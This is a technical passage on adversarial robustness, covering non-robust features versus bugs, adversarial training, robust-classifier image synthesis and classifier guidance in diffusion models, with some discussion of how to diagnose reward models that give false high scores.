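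Some of the low values could instead come from images that already lie close to the attacked network's decision boundary, where a slight change in a shared feature is enough to change its prediction. The other four networks' output would then barely change, and D would classify the example as a bug even though the attack used a real feature.

The adversarially trained network has a higher share of bugs at 8/255 than the ordinary one, but far fewer attacks succeed against it. It keeps 61.6% accuracy at this limit, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against both weaknesses.

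SAM seems to protect mainly against bugs. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest input change that could fool a network by altering the features it shared with the other networks. The average Euclidean length of this change was 0.38 for both the ordinary network and the SAM network, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. A developer who found that a model relied on a non-robust feature would therefore gain little by switching to SAM.

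Random edits are another way to tell bugs from features. Crawford and colleagues had trained their network on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, so such edits should not change its answers to ordinary images. They made adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255, some with ordinary PGD and some with Nakkiran's method, and then randomly edited both sets. The network still assigned the PGD examples to their target class 95.1% of the time. It did so for the Nakkiran examples only 3.9% of the time, and assigned them to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

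This check used examples that Crawford and colleagues had deliberately made non-transferable, so it does not confirm that the low values of D under weak attacks are all due to bugs. They also warn that the two kinds of example probably lie on a spectrum, and that the measure may fail when separate training runs produce very different models.

### What each cause predicts

A developer can run the following tests on a single false high score or, preferably, on a large set of them. The entries for visible shortcuts and extrapolation mostly follow from their definitions. The image experiments also support the entries for features and bugs.

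| Test | Non-robust feature | Adversarial bug | Visible shortcut | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the input with separately trained evaluators | Often high | Low | High if their training data share the shortcut | They may disagree |
| Train a new evaluator on relabeled inputs and test it on ordinary data | Better than chance | No better than chance | Better than chance | Either result |
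| Make small random edits that keep the true label | Score mostly survives | Score often collapses | Score survives unless the edit removes the shortcut | Score mostly survives |
| Score the input with a robust evaluator | Low | Low | High | Either result |
| Score random inputs | Low | Low | Low unless they contain the shortcut | High if the evaluator favours strange inputs in general |

Transfer rates need a baseline because even ordinary adversarial examples often fail to transfer. In Nakkiran's experiment, nearly half of the ordinary PGD examples with a limit of 8/255 failed to fool a new network with the same architecture. One failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of a bug in a single model, while a success rate near 1% over many examples is strong evidence. Successful transfer rules out such a bug, but the cause could still be either a non-robust feature or a visible shortcut.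 For example, two evaluators can learn the same preference for long answers.

Relabeling and retraining tests whether the optimized pattern predicts the label on new data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on bugs would learn to depend on something useless for classifying ordinary images. The labels should be shifted rather than randomized, because Goh showed that robust features can leak into the dataset when labels are random. This test takes the most computation because it needs thousands of optimized inputs and a full training run.

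The edits should be random, not found by search. In the linear example, random changes barely move the score, but the changes of the same size that lower it most would bring the attacked input from +1.04 back to −3. To test a suspected shortcut, the developer should instead make a targeted edit, such as cutting an answer to half its length without removing anything important.

A robust evaluator gives a low score to inputs that rely on non-robust features within the perturbation set it trained on. Robust training often reduces accuracy, so the evaluator may also give low scores to good inputs, and the developer should check that it still scores ordinary good inputs highly. Because bugs in one model seldom affect another, a low score from the robust evaluator does not by itself distinguish a bug from a non-robust feature, but the transfer test can.

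Extrapolation is the hardest cause to identify from these results. If the optimizer sets the first coordinate of the linear example to 50, a second evaluator will also give the input a high score, because that coordinate predicts the label on ordinary data. But if the optimizer moves in a direction in which the training data never varied, the data doesn't determine the score, and separately trained evaluators may give very different scores. Distance from the training data is a more direct sign of extrapolation, if the developer has a sensible way to measure it.

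### Features that overlap

The table treats non-robust features as separate from what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that the two often overlap. A network might respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That part predicts the class, and a small perturbation can imitate or hide it. On this view, a perturbation that looks meaningless on its own may still be related to something people use to recognize the animal.

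They tested this using both kinds of edited data set from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on relabeled adversarial images, which should make it rely on non-robust features. They then tested it on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the class. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifier should do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the classifier trained with random target labels had an accuracy of 21.4% to 23.4%, depending on which robust network had produced the test images. With a fixed change of labels, which controls for leakage, accuracy was 11.1% to 14.3%. With the same control on a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 21.8% to 24.4%. Springer and colleagues compare the ImageNet figures with a chance level of 11.1%, which assumes classes of equal size.

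The controlled CIFAR-10 result is only slightly above chance, and the classifier may also have used separate non-robust features that robustifying the images had not removed. Crawford and colleagues cite the overlap itself as a possible reason these features remain. If a network builds its robust features out of non-robust ones, an edit cannot remove the non-robust features and keep the robust ones.

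Overlap also affects the choice of a second evaluator. Springer and colleagues report that adversarial examples made with robust classifiers transfer better than those made with ordinary ones, so a high score from an ordinary classifier is a weak check on images optimized against a robust one. This fits Santurkar and colleagues' explanation for their surprisingly high Inception Score.

### Which changes to a text should count

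For images, researchers usually limit perturbations to small pixel changes because people barely notice them, although Engstrom and colleagues agree that these are only a small part of the changes a model should withstand. Text has no set of perturbations that everyone accepts, so whether a feature counts as robust can depend on which rewrites a tester permits.

Token swaps are the easiest edits to count and search, but limiting their number does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. Suppose a tester allows five swaps in a 200-token answer. Five synonym swaps may change nothing that matters, but a single swap can turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg and make a correct answer dangerous.

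Paraphrases can replace almost every token while keeping the meaning. They match the idea of a label-preserving change more closely, but the meaning has to be checked, often by another language model that may have weaknesses of its own. Wording can also be part of quality, so a clumsy paraphrase may deserve a lower score. The benchmark reWordBench tests reward models on reworded inputs, but the definition requires searching for the worst rewording rather than testing a few.

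An inserted sentence leaves the original text intact. An irrelevant sentence usually makes the answer slightly worse, so the true label can drop a little but should not rise. Tamber and colleagues could therefore count any rise in score as a failure. This rule does not work for sentences that add a correction or a useful warning.

Whether length is a robust feature depends on which edits are allowed. It is robust if an optimizer can only swap tokens one for one, since the number of tokens can't change, but non-robust if the optimizer can insert tokens, since it can then lengthen any bad answer. Visible shortcuts are therefore harder to distinguish from non-robust features in text than in images, where the shortcuts are visible and the non-robust features usually are not.

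Inserting empty characters may be the closest text equivalent to a small pixel change, since the reader sees no difference. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such insertions exposed weaknesses in models that check answers. This set of changes is safe but very narrow, and a developer can remove the problem by stripping the characters before scoring. For a policy that writes ordinary prose, a mixture of paraphrases and insertions covers more of what it might produce. A claim that a reward model relies on non-robust features means little unless it names the set of changes used in the test.

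### The trained gibberish

The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is unusually easy to test because almost any edit preserves its true label. Gibberish with some tokens removed or reordered is still gibberish. Random tokens score low, so the model does not give high scores to strange text in general. The high scores could still come from extrapolation in a particular direction, since the optimized text is also very unlike normal training data.

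The truncation test is a partial edit test. The responses made by identity mapping lost most of their score without their last eighth, as one would expect of a bug, but training had rewarded only complete responses, which could also explain the drop. The test also removed one large block, so replacing a few random tokens throughout the text would be a better comparison with the random image edits. One response repeats the name of a reserved token, which does not appear in ordinary text. Training may have taught the reward model very little about that token, and deleting every copy and rescoring the text would show whether it contributes to the high score.

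Zhang and colleagues attacked the Llama and Qwen reward models separately and do not report how the gibberish from each attack scores on the other model. Testing this would need no further optimization. A high score would suggest that the gibberish relies on something both models learned, and a low score would suggest that it relies on a quirk of the attacked model.

They also don't report a relabel-and-retrain test, which provides the main evidence for non-robust features in image classifiers, and neither do Huang and colleagues. To run one on a reward model, an experimenter could take ordinary comparisons and edit each worse response, within a stated perturbation set, until it outscores the better one. The experimenter would then swap the labels, train a new reward model on these pairs alone and test it on unedited comparisons. Accuracy above 50% would mean that the edits contained patterns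 that predict preferences in ordinary text. Accuracy below 50% would mean that the new model had learned to prefer visibly worse answers. Because reward models start from pretrained language models, the experimenter should also train a control on the same texts with random labels.

To test the gibberish itself, each training pair could contain an optimized string and a random string, with the optimized one labeled as better. If a reward model trained on these pairs did no better than the control on ordinary comparisons, non-robust features would be an unlikely explanation. Without this result, a bug and extrapolation both remain plausible.

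### The reward model that favoured apologies

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reinforcement learning made the policy apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. They present this as a case study of how overoptimization starts, but include no experiment to separate the possible causes.

A visible shortcut is the most likely explanation, because people can name the pattern and it could easily correlate with good labels. For instance, many polite refusals contain an apology, and labelers may prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. If the reward model learned its preference this way, other reward models trained on the same comparisons should share it. A reward model robust only to small token swaps would probably share it too.

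The most informative test would be to score several hundred answers of varying quality with and without an added "I'm sorry". If the apology raised the scores of good and bad answers alike, that would confirm that the reward model uses it as a shortcut. If the score kept rising with five or twenty apologies, far more than any training example contained, the model would also be extrapolating. Training on new comparisons in which an unnecessary apology makes the answer worse would address the shortcut, while limiting the optimization would only restrict how far the policy could exploit it.

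Huang and colleagues also compared the policy's activations on responses they had sorted by hand as overoptimized or normal. The average similarity was 0.67 among overoptimized responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the groups. This difference could help a developer detect overoptimized responses during training, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because any two groups of text with different styles could produce similar figures.

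## Training an image classifier to withstand optimization

Adversarial training makes an image classifier rely less on non-robust features and changes what an optimizer produces. Gradient ascent against an ordinary classifier mostly adds noise to the image, but against an adversarially trained one it tends to add visible parts of objects in the target class.

### The training loop

The adversarial training objective from earlier is a min-max problem: find the weights that minimize the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Nobody can find those worst versions exactly for a deep network, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* approximates them with PGD. Each round of training has three steps:

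1. Take a batch of labeled photographs and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on the images to raise the loss for the correct label.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, still with the original labels.

The weight update treats the altered images as constants, even though changing the weights can change which images are worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that a small gradient descent step computed at the exact worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

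For CIFAR-10, the limit was 8 brightness levels per pixel, and PGD took seven steps of 2 levels. Each weight update therefore needs seven gradients for the images and one for the weights, so training costs roughly eight times as much as usual. The network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
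| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD against a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Images optimized against the ordinary copy lowered the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 points. A robust classifier is therefore a useful check on images optimized against an ordinary one, though it is a weaker check on images optimized against another robust classifier.

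The method depends on PGD finding inputs close to the worst ones. To test this, the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This makes it less likely that PGD was regularly missing much worse inputs, although a gradient search cannot rule out an isolated bad input that gradients don't lead to.

Replacing PGD with a single large gradient step saves most of the extra computation, but the network may learn to recognize the narrow range of images that one step produces and remain vulnerable to PGD. Researchers are still trying to make single-step training reliable. In *SORA* (2026), an earlier single-step method kept 1.90% accuracy on a set of pathology images under AutoAttack, while the new method kept 35.54%. Training against PGD can also fail when the network is small. Some small networks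 trained this way gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task by ordinary training.

### Choosing the norm and the radius

The norm measures the size of a change, and the radius is the largest size allowed. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these range from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 3 lets an attack change every value by about 2/255, or turn three black pixels white. A limit of 4/255 per value rules out the second change but lets an attack change every value by 4/255, which has a Euclidean length of about 6. Each limit allows changes that the other doesn't, so training against one may not protect against everything the other allows.

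The radius must also be small enough to preserve the true label. If an attack could change each pixel value by more than half its range, it could turn every photograph into the same gray square, and no classifier could then label the photographs correctly.

A smaller radius may suit image synthesis. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) edited images with a classifier trained at a Euclidean radius of only 0.05. They call it quasi-robust because it would not withstand ordinary attacks. It was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier but had more structured gradients. Strongly robust classifiers, by contrast, tended to lose fine edges and details. Their method also constrains the image in several other ways, so the results are only partly due to the classifier.

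### Generating an image with a robust classifier

Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to make images without a separate image generator. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a Euclidean radius of 3. To make an image of class y, they drew a random starting image x₀, called a seed, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of that class's training photographs. They then used PGD to solve

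x = argmin of L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classification loss, with 60 steps of length 1 and ε = 40. This is a targeted attack: it lowers the loss for a chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

PGD from a fixed starting point always gives the same image, so the variety comes from the seed. Each seed is the class's average photograph plus a random mixture of the ways individual photographs differ from it. Santurkar and colleagues computed the covariance of these differences at a quarter of the resolution to keep it manageable, then enlarged the resulting seeds. The seeds look like blurred patches of typical colours, so the object has to come from the classifier's gradient.

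The resulting images contain recognizable animals and objects. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) altered CIFAR-10 photographs with large targeted attacks. The attacks added features of the target class when run against a robust ResNet-18, but not when run against an ordinary one. Earlier methods for generating images with ordinary classifiers needed hand-designed or learned constraints to keep the images natural.

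The min-max objective does not guarantee this result. A change of length 40 is 13 times the radius used in training and averages about 26 brightness levels per value, so the finished image lies far outside the perturbation set around its seed. The gradients evidently remain useful well beyond the region where training controlled the classifier's output.

The seed already carries some information about the class, which makes it harder to judge how much the classifier contributed. Other experiments avoid this problem. Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of optimization to turn hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals, and apples into oranges. They selected most of their examples at random, which guards against showing only the successes, but they report no human ratings of how often the target class was recognizable. The images' high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism,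 for the reasons given earlier.

The researchers shrank photographs eightfold, used the classifier to restore the detail, and compared the results with the originals. The measured gain over ordinary interpolation was small. The classifier's images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-by-pixel agreement with the original, of 21.53, compared with 21.30 for interpolation. They looked considerably sharper, but some of the added detail may have been plausible rather than correct.

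The ImageNet classifier used to make these images was only 45% accurate. Accuracy measures how often the classifier ranks the right label above 999 others, including many similar breeds of dog, but synthesis needs only a gradient towards a label someone has already chosen. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues do require an accurate classifier, because their method uses the classifier's prediction on a source image as the target label, and a wrong prediction would steer the optimization towards the wrong class.

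### Why robust gradients look meaningful

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients when following its gradient towards a class changes an image in ways people associate with that class. Researchers usually judge this by eye. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues mention two earlier proposals for why robust classifiers have this property. Adversarial training may make the classifier easier to invert, or it may keep the gradients close to the set of natural images.

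*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) develops the second idea. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the paper treats this part as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Training examples all lie on the manifold, so ordinary training does little to control how the score changes in directions that leave it. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related earlier result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

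As a two-coordinate example, suppose every training input has x₂ = 0 and the classifier's score is x₁ + 5x₂. The 5 could be any other number without changing the training predictions. But an optimizer that follows the gradient (1, 5) mostly changes x₂, which is meaningless for this data. If training also penalizes the squared length of the gradient, it drives the weight on x₂ to zero, because shrinking the weight on x₁ makes the predictions worse, while shrinking the weight on x₂ doesn't affect them. The gradient then points along the data, even though the penalty treats both coordinates alike.

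To measure this property, Srinivas and colleagues add random noise u to an input and separate the part u_off that leaves the manifold. They compute

ρ = E[ ( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² ] / E[ ( f(x + u) − f(x) )² ],

where f is the score for one class. A low ρ means that the score responds mainly to changes along the manifold. They prove that for very small normal noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. In the example, this share is 25/26, or 96%, before the penalty and zero after it.

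They also distinguish the signal, the parts of an image that help determine its label, from distractors such as an irrelevant background. The gradient of the best possible classifier would involve only the signal, because changing a distractor would not change the probability of any label. To test this, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. Relative to noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected a robust network much less than an ordinary one.

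On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks by several robust methods and at many strengths. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. Stronger training at first reduced only the response to off-manifold noise. Past a certain strength, it also reduced the response to noise along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. Gradients were most meaningful at intermediate strengths. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues' preference for a small radius is consistent with this, but neither result gives a radius that would suit every task.

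Srinivas and colleagues estimated how meaningful a gradient was by its visual similarity to the gradient of log p(x | y), which they took from a diffusion model. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. It also fits poorly with their own distinction, because log p(x | y) describes how likely the whole image is, including the background. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's gradient is

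∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x),

and the subtraction removes whatever does not depend on the class.

The manifold account also differs from the one Ilyas and colleagues give. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ carries no information about the label, so a network's reliance on it would be a quirk of that network. The theorem of Ilyas and colleagues concerns directions in which the data vary little but which do predict the label, and it shows that robust training turns the gradient away from them. The relabeling experiment supports their account for at least part of the effect, because a new classifier could not have learned the correct classes from uninformative directions. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two accounts, because the autoencoder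 may discard informative directions in which the data vary little, and these would then be counted as off the manifold.

### Whether aligned gradients bring robustness

Robust training leads to aligned gradients, but the reverse might also hold. To find out, Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unaltered photographs with the loss

L(x, y) + λ Σ over classes t of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ],

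where cos measures whether two gradients point in the same direction and g(x, t) is a reference gradient towards class t. For their best version, they took g from a diffusion model by the Bayes' rule formula above. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are versions of AutoAttack, with limits on either Euclidean length or the change to each pixel.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | 8/255 per pixel | 16/255 per pixel |
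|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% | 0.50% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 25.26% | 37.59% | 8.02% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% | 1.92% |

Aligning the gradients made the classifier robust without training it on any adversarial examples. Increasing λ made the image changes more meaningful and the classifier more robust. Adding the same alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 43.54% to 45.78%.

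The gradients may not have to be meaningful to people. In a cruder version, Ganz and colleagues picked one arbitrary training photograph per class and pointed every reference gradient for that class towards it. The resulting classifier still had 46.63% accuracy at length 0.5. One photograph of a dog is a poor guide to making any given picture more dog-like, so some of the robustness may come from replacing erratic gradients with almost any coarse, photograph-like ones. The method loses more accuracy on unaltered photographs than either kind of adversarial training in the table.

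### What robust training costs

The table also shows that the protection depends closely on the perturbation set. The accuracy of the network trained at length 0.5 fell from 60.82% to 18.81% when the perturbation was twice as long, and to 19.63% when the limit applied to each pixel instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the limit used in training.

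An optimizer that isn't restricted to small changes can still search for images that are very different from any photograph but get falsely high scores. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability, including images of this kind. The paper reports that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. A 99% score from a robust classifier may therefore be a warning sign, since few real photographs would get one.

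To measure how much accuracy robust models lose, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model in each category and the average accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models of exactly the same architecture.

| Data and attack limit | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, AutoAttack | Best ordinary model | Average gap, same architecture |
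|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | −8.5 points |

The last column gives the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have other advantages, such as a stronger architecture. It still mixes training recipes, and for CIFAR-100 it includes only ten models. The average gap for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is almost the same as the 7.9-point loss in the 2017 experiment.

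All four of these robust models date from 2024, as do the newest models in Bunzel's comparison. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often test much smaller networks, so their lower figures do not show that progress has reversed. For example, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports 26% to 51% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on three data sets. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports a lower bound, certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier can prove that the classifier's answer stays correct under every permitted change.

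### A classifier that preferred blue skies

Adversarially trained classifiers can still rely on visible shortcuts. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras so that they could turn photographs of zebras into horses. A classifier trained with a limit on how much each pixel could change had apparently learned to associate horses with blue skies, so optimizing a zebra photograph towards "horse" did not produce a plausible horse.

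A blue sky is a robust feature in the technical sense. Turning a brown or green background blue takes a far larger change than the attack used in training could make, so the training did not discourage the classifier from using this cue. Santurkar and colleagues blame the simplicity of the task, which lets a classifier succeed without learning much about the animals, and recommend richer training data.

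Classifiers trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length gave convincing translations on the same data, but this does not show that the norm removes background shortcuts. The radius was 5, and an attack of that length can shift the average of a whole colour channel by only about six brightness levels. That training would not have penalized a preference for blue skies either, and the classifier may have learned stripes instead.

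A robust classifier at least makes such a shortcut easier to find. A developer can run a large targeted attack on a few dozen photographs and look at what changes. If the sky turns blue and the stripes remain, the classifier has learned the wrong cue. The same test on an ordinary classifier would mostly produce noise, which could hide the shortcut.

### Generating images from classifiers since 2019

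Recent work still relies on the main finding of Santurkar and colleagues, that the gradients of robust classifiers are useful for changing images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find meaningful paths from one image to another. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* trains a classifier with PGD and uses its gradients to guide an image generator. The 45% accuracy of the 2019 classifier is no longer typical. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 77.35% for 2024, up from 62.56% for 2019. Bunzel did not test whether the newer models produce better images.

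The idea that a classifier alone is enough has less support. In 2019, images made with a classifier alone already had a much worse FID than BigGAN's, and the later methods described here mostly combine the classifier with a generator or further constraints. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) instead trains a single model to classify, resist attacks and generate images. The model has an energy function, which should be low for images that resemble the training data and high for unusual ones. Each training step searches for adversarial examples with high energy, then updates the weights to reduce the difference in energy between these examples and the original photographs. This gives the model a measure of how unusual an image is, which softmax probabilities do not provide.

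## Steering an image generator with a classifier or a learned reward

If an image is made using only a classifier, the classifier has to determine everything in it, from the outline of an animal to the texture of its fur. A classifier that steers an image generator only has to favour some of the images the generator could already produce. Generators rarely produce images unlike their training data, which rules out many false high scores. How well this protection works depends on how strongly the classifier steers the generator.

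### Diffusion sampling and the guidance term

A diffusion model learns from photographs mixed with noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t and t. At each denoising step, the generator uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, then adds a little fresh noise. The prediction also shows which small changes would make the noisy image more probable, because ∇ log p(x_t) is approximately the predicted noise times −1/√(1 − α_t).

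Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which adds s ∇ log p(y | x_t) to this direction, where y is the requested class and s is the guidance scale. The classifier is trained on noisy photographs and takes the noise level as an extra input. For an image that is almost pure noise, its best prediction gives every class about the same probability.

### Guidance as optimization with a KL penalty

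The sum of the two gradients is itself the gradient of a log probability:

∇ log p(x) + s ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log [ p(x) · p(y | x)^s ].

Ideal guidance therefore samples from the distribution

q*(x) = p(x) · p(y | x)^s / Z,

where p(x) is the generator's own distribution, or prior, and the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same solution. Take log p(y | x) as the reward and let β be the weight of the penalty. The objective for a new distribution q can then be rearranged, with s = 1/β:

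E_q[ log p(y | x) ] − β KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q*. Raising the guidance scale thus has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and a scale of 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1.

Suppose that images which really show the requested class make up 0.1 of the generator's output, and that the classifier gives them a probability of 0.8. False high scores make up 0.000001 of the output and get a probability of 0.999. Under ideal guidance, the ratio of genuine images to false ones is

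100,000 × (0.8 / 0.999)^s.

At s = 1, genuine images are about 80,000 times as common as false ones, and at s = 40 they are still 14 times as common. The two are equally common at s = log(100,000) / log(0.999/0.8) ≈ 52. At s = 100, false images are about 44,000 times as common as genuine ones.

The threshold is this high partly because a log probability cannot exceed zero. Genuine images score −0.22, so a false image can gain at most 0.22 over them for each unit of s. If the classifier gave genuine images a probability of only 0.3, as it might for a breed of dog with many lookalikes, the threshold would drop to about 10. A reward model's score has no fixed upper limit. A false image that scored five points higher than a genuine one would overcome the same prior at s = 2.3.

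Real guidance approximates this distribution. At a noisy step, exact guidance would use the average of p(y | x₀)^s over the clean images that x_t could still become. Classifier guidance instead averages the class probability and then raises the result to the power s. The two agree at s = 1 but generally not at other scales. If half of the possible clean images have a class probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the exact factor at s = 2 is 0.41, while classifier guidance uses 0.25. The classifier's gradient also contains errors, and the generator takes a limited number of steps. The earlier example shows why a prior helps, but 52 is not a safe limit for any actual generator.

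### Doubts about an ordinary classifier's gradient

Training controls a classifier's probabilities, whereas guidance uses their gradient. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad restate Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret's proof of the result mentioned earlier, that the gradients can change while the loss stays the same. Adding the same function g(x) to the raw value that the network computes for each class, before the softmax, multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, loss and accuracy therefore stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each raw value changes by ∇g(x).

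The proof matters less for guidance than Kawar and colleagues suggest, because guidance follows the gradient of log p(y | x_t), where g also cancels. Changing g would therefore not affect the generated images. The loss gradient that PGD follows does not depend on g either, which counts against their argument that adversarial training removes the freedom to choose g.

A weaker argument, that low loss does not ensure a useful gradient, does apply to guidance. Suppose the raw value for one class contains a ripple with a height of 0.001 that repeats every 0.001 units along some direction. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope of that raw value by up to 6.3. Training on noisy images should smooth out some of these ripples. Kawar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that noise makes gradients easier for people to interpret, though less so than adversarial training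 does.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans raised the doubt that guidance might improve classifier-based measures such as FID without making the images look better. Kawar and colleagues reply that a robust classifier's gradients show features people recognize, so they are not adversarial in this sense. However, adversarial examples made with robust classifiers transfer especially well to other classifiers, so this reply is not fully convincing, and human ratings are a better test of image quality.

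### Guidance with a robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues kept the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and trained it adversarially on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images. They added noise to each image at a random level, then ran PGD on the noisy image for at most seven steps, limiting the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 0.5.

PGD stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Early in training, the classifier got most noisy images wrong without any attack, so it learned mainly from unattacked images. The attacks became harder as it improved. Kawar and colleagues consider this crucial, because heavy noise and a full attack together can overwhelm a classifier that has barely started to learn.

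They then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model with each classifier and generated 50,000 images per method. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, s = 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
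| Robust classifier, s = 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The ordinary classifier achieved 96% of the total improvement in FID. The robust classifier's further gain of 0.12 is small, and the paper gives only one FID value per method, with no estimate of random variation. The generator takes the class label as an input, so even the images made without guidance were conditioned on the class.

The two classifiers also ran at different scales, each at the scale that had given it the best results. A higher scale usually raises precision and lowers recall, so part of the difference in these columns comes from the scale. With both at s = 1, the ordinary classifier had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, and the robust one had 0.82 and 0.56. The robust classifier did at least as well on both measures at every scale up to 4, which is better evidence of a real advantage than the FID values.

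On CIFAR-10, the best FID was 7.62 with the ordinary classifier, 7.58 with the robust one, and 7.67 without guidance. Kawar and colleagues picked the robust classifier from 15 training settings with FIDs between 7.60 and 7.67, so the 0.04 difference between the two classifiers is too small to mean much.

For the human survey, they generated one pair of images for each of 200 classes, using the same random seed for both classifiers. Raters saw the class name and chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the name, or said the two were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. The robust classifier's image got more votes in 61.5% of pairs, and the ordinary classifier's did in 31.5%. Among raters who chose a side, more than 80% preferred the robust classifier's image in 21.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 8.5%.

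The preference is modest but too consistent across pairs to be luck. It may not be entirely due to robustness, because the survey compared the robust classifier at s = 1 with the ordinary one at s = 0.5. Stronger guidance also reduces variety, which raters cannot notice when they see only one image from each method. A survey with both classifiers at the same scale would separate the effect of robustness from that of guidance strength.

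### How much the generator already prevents

Kawar and colleagues also used each classifier to change photographs directly, without the diffusion model, by running seven PGD steps with the change limited to a Euclidean distance of 100. The steps mostly added noise when they used the ordinary classifier, but added recognizable parts of the target class when they used the robust one. The difference was much clearer than in the guided images, as one would expect if the diffusion model's prior already suppresses most of the noise that an ordinary classifier's gradient would add.

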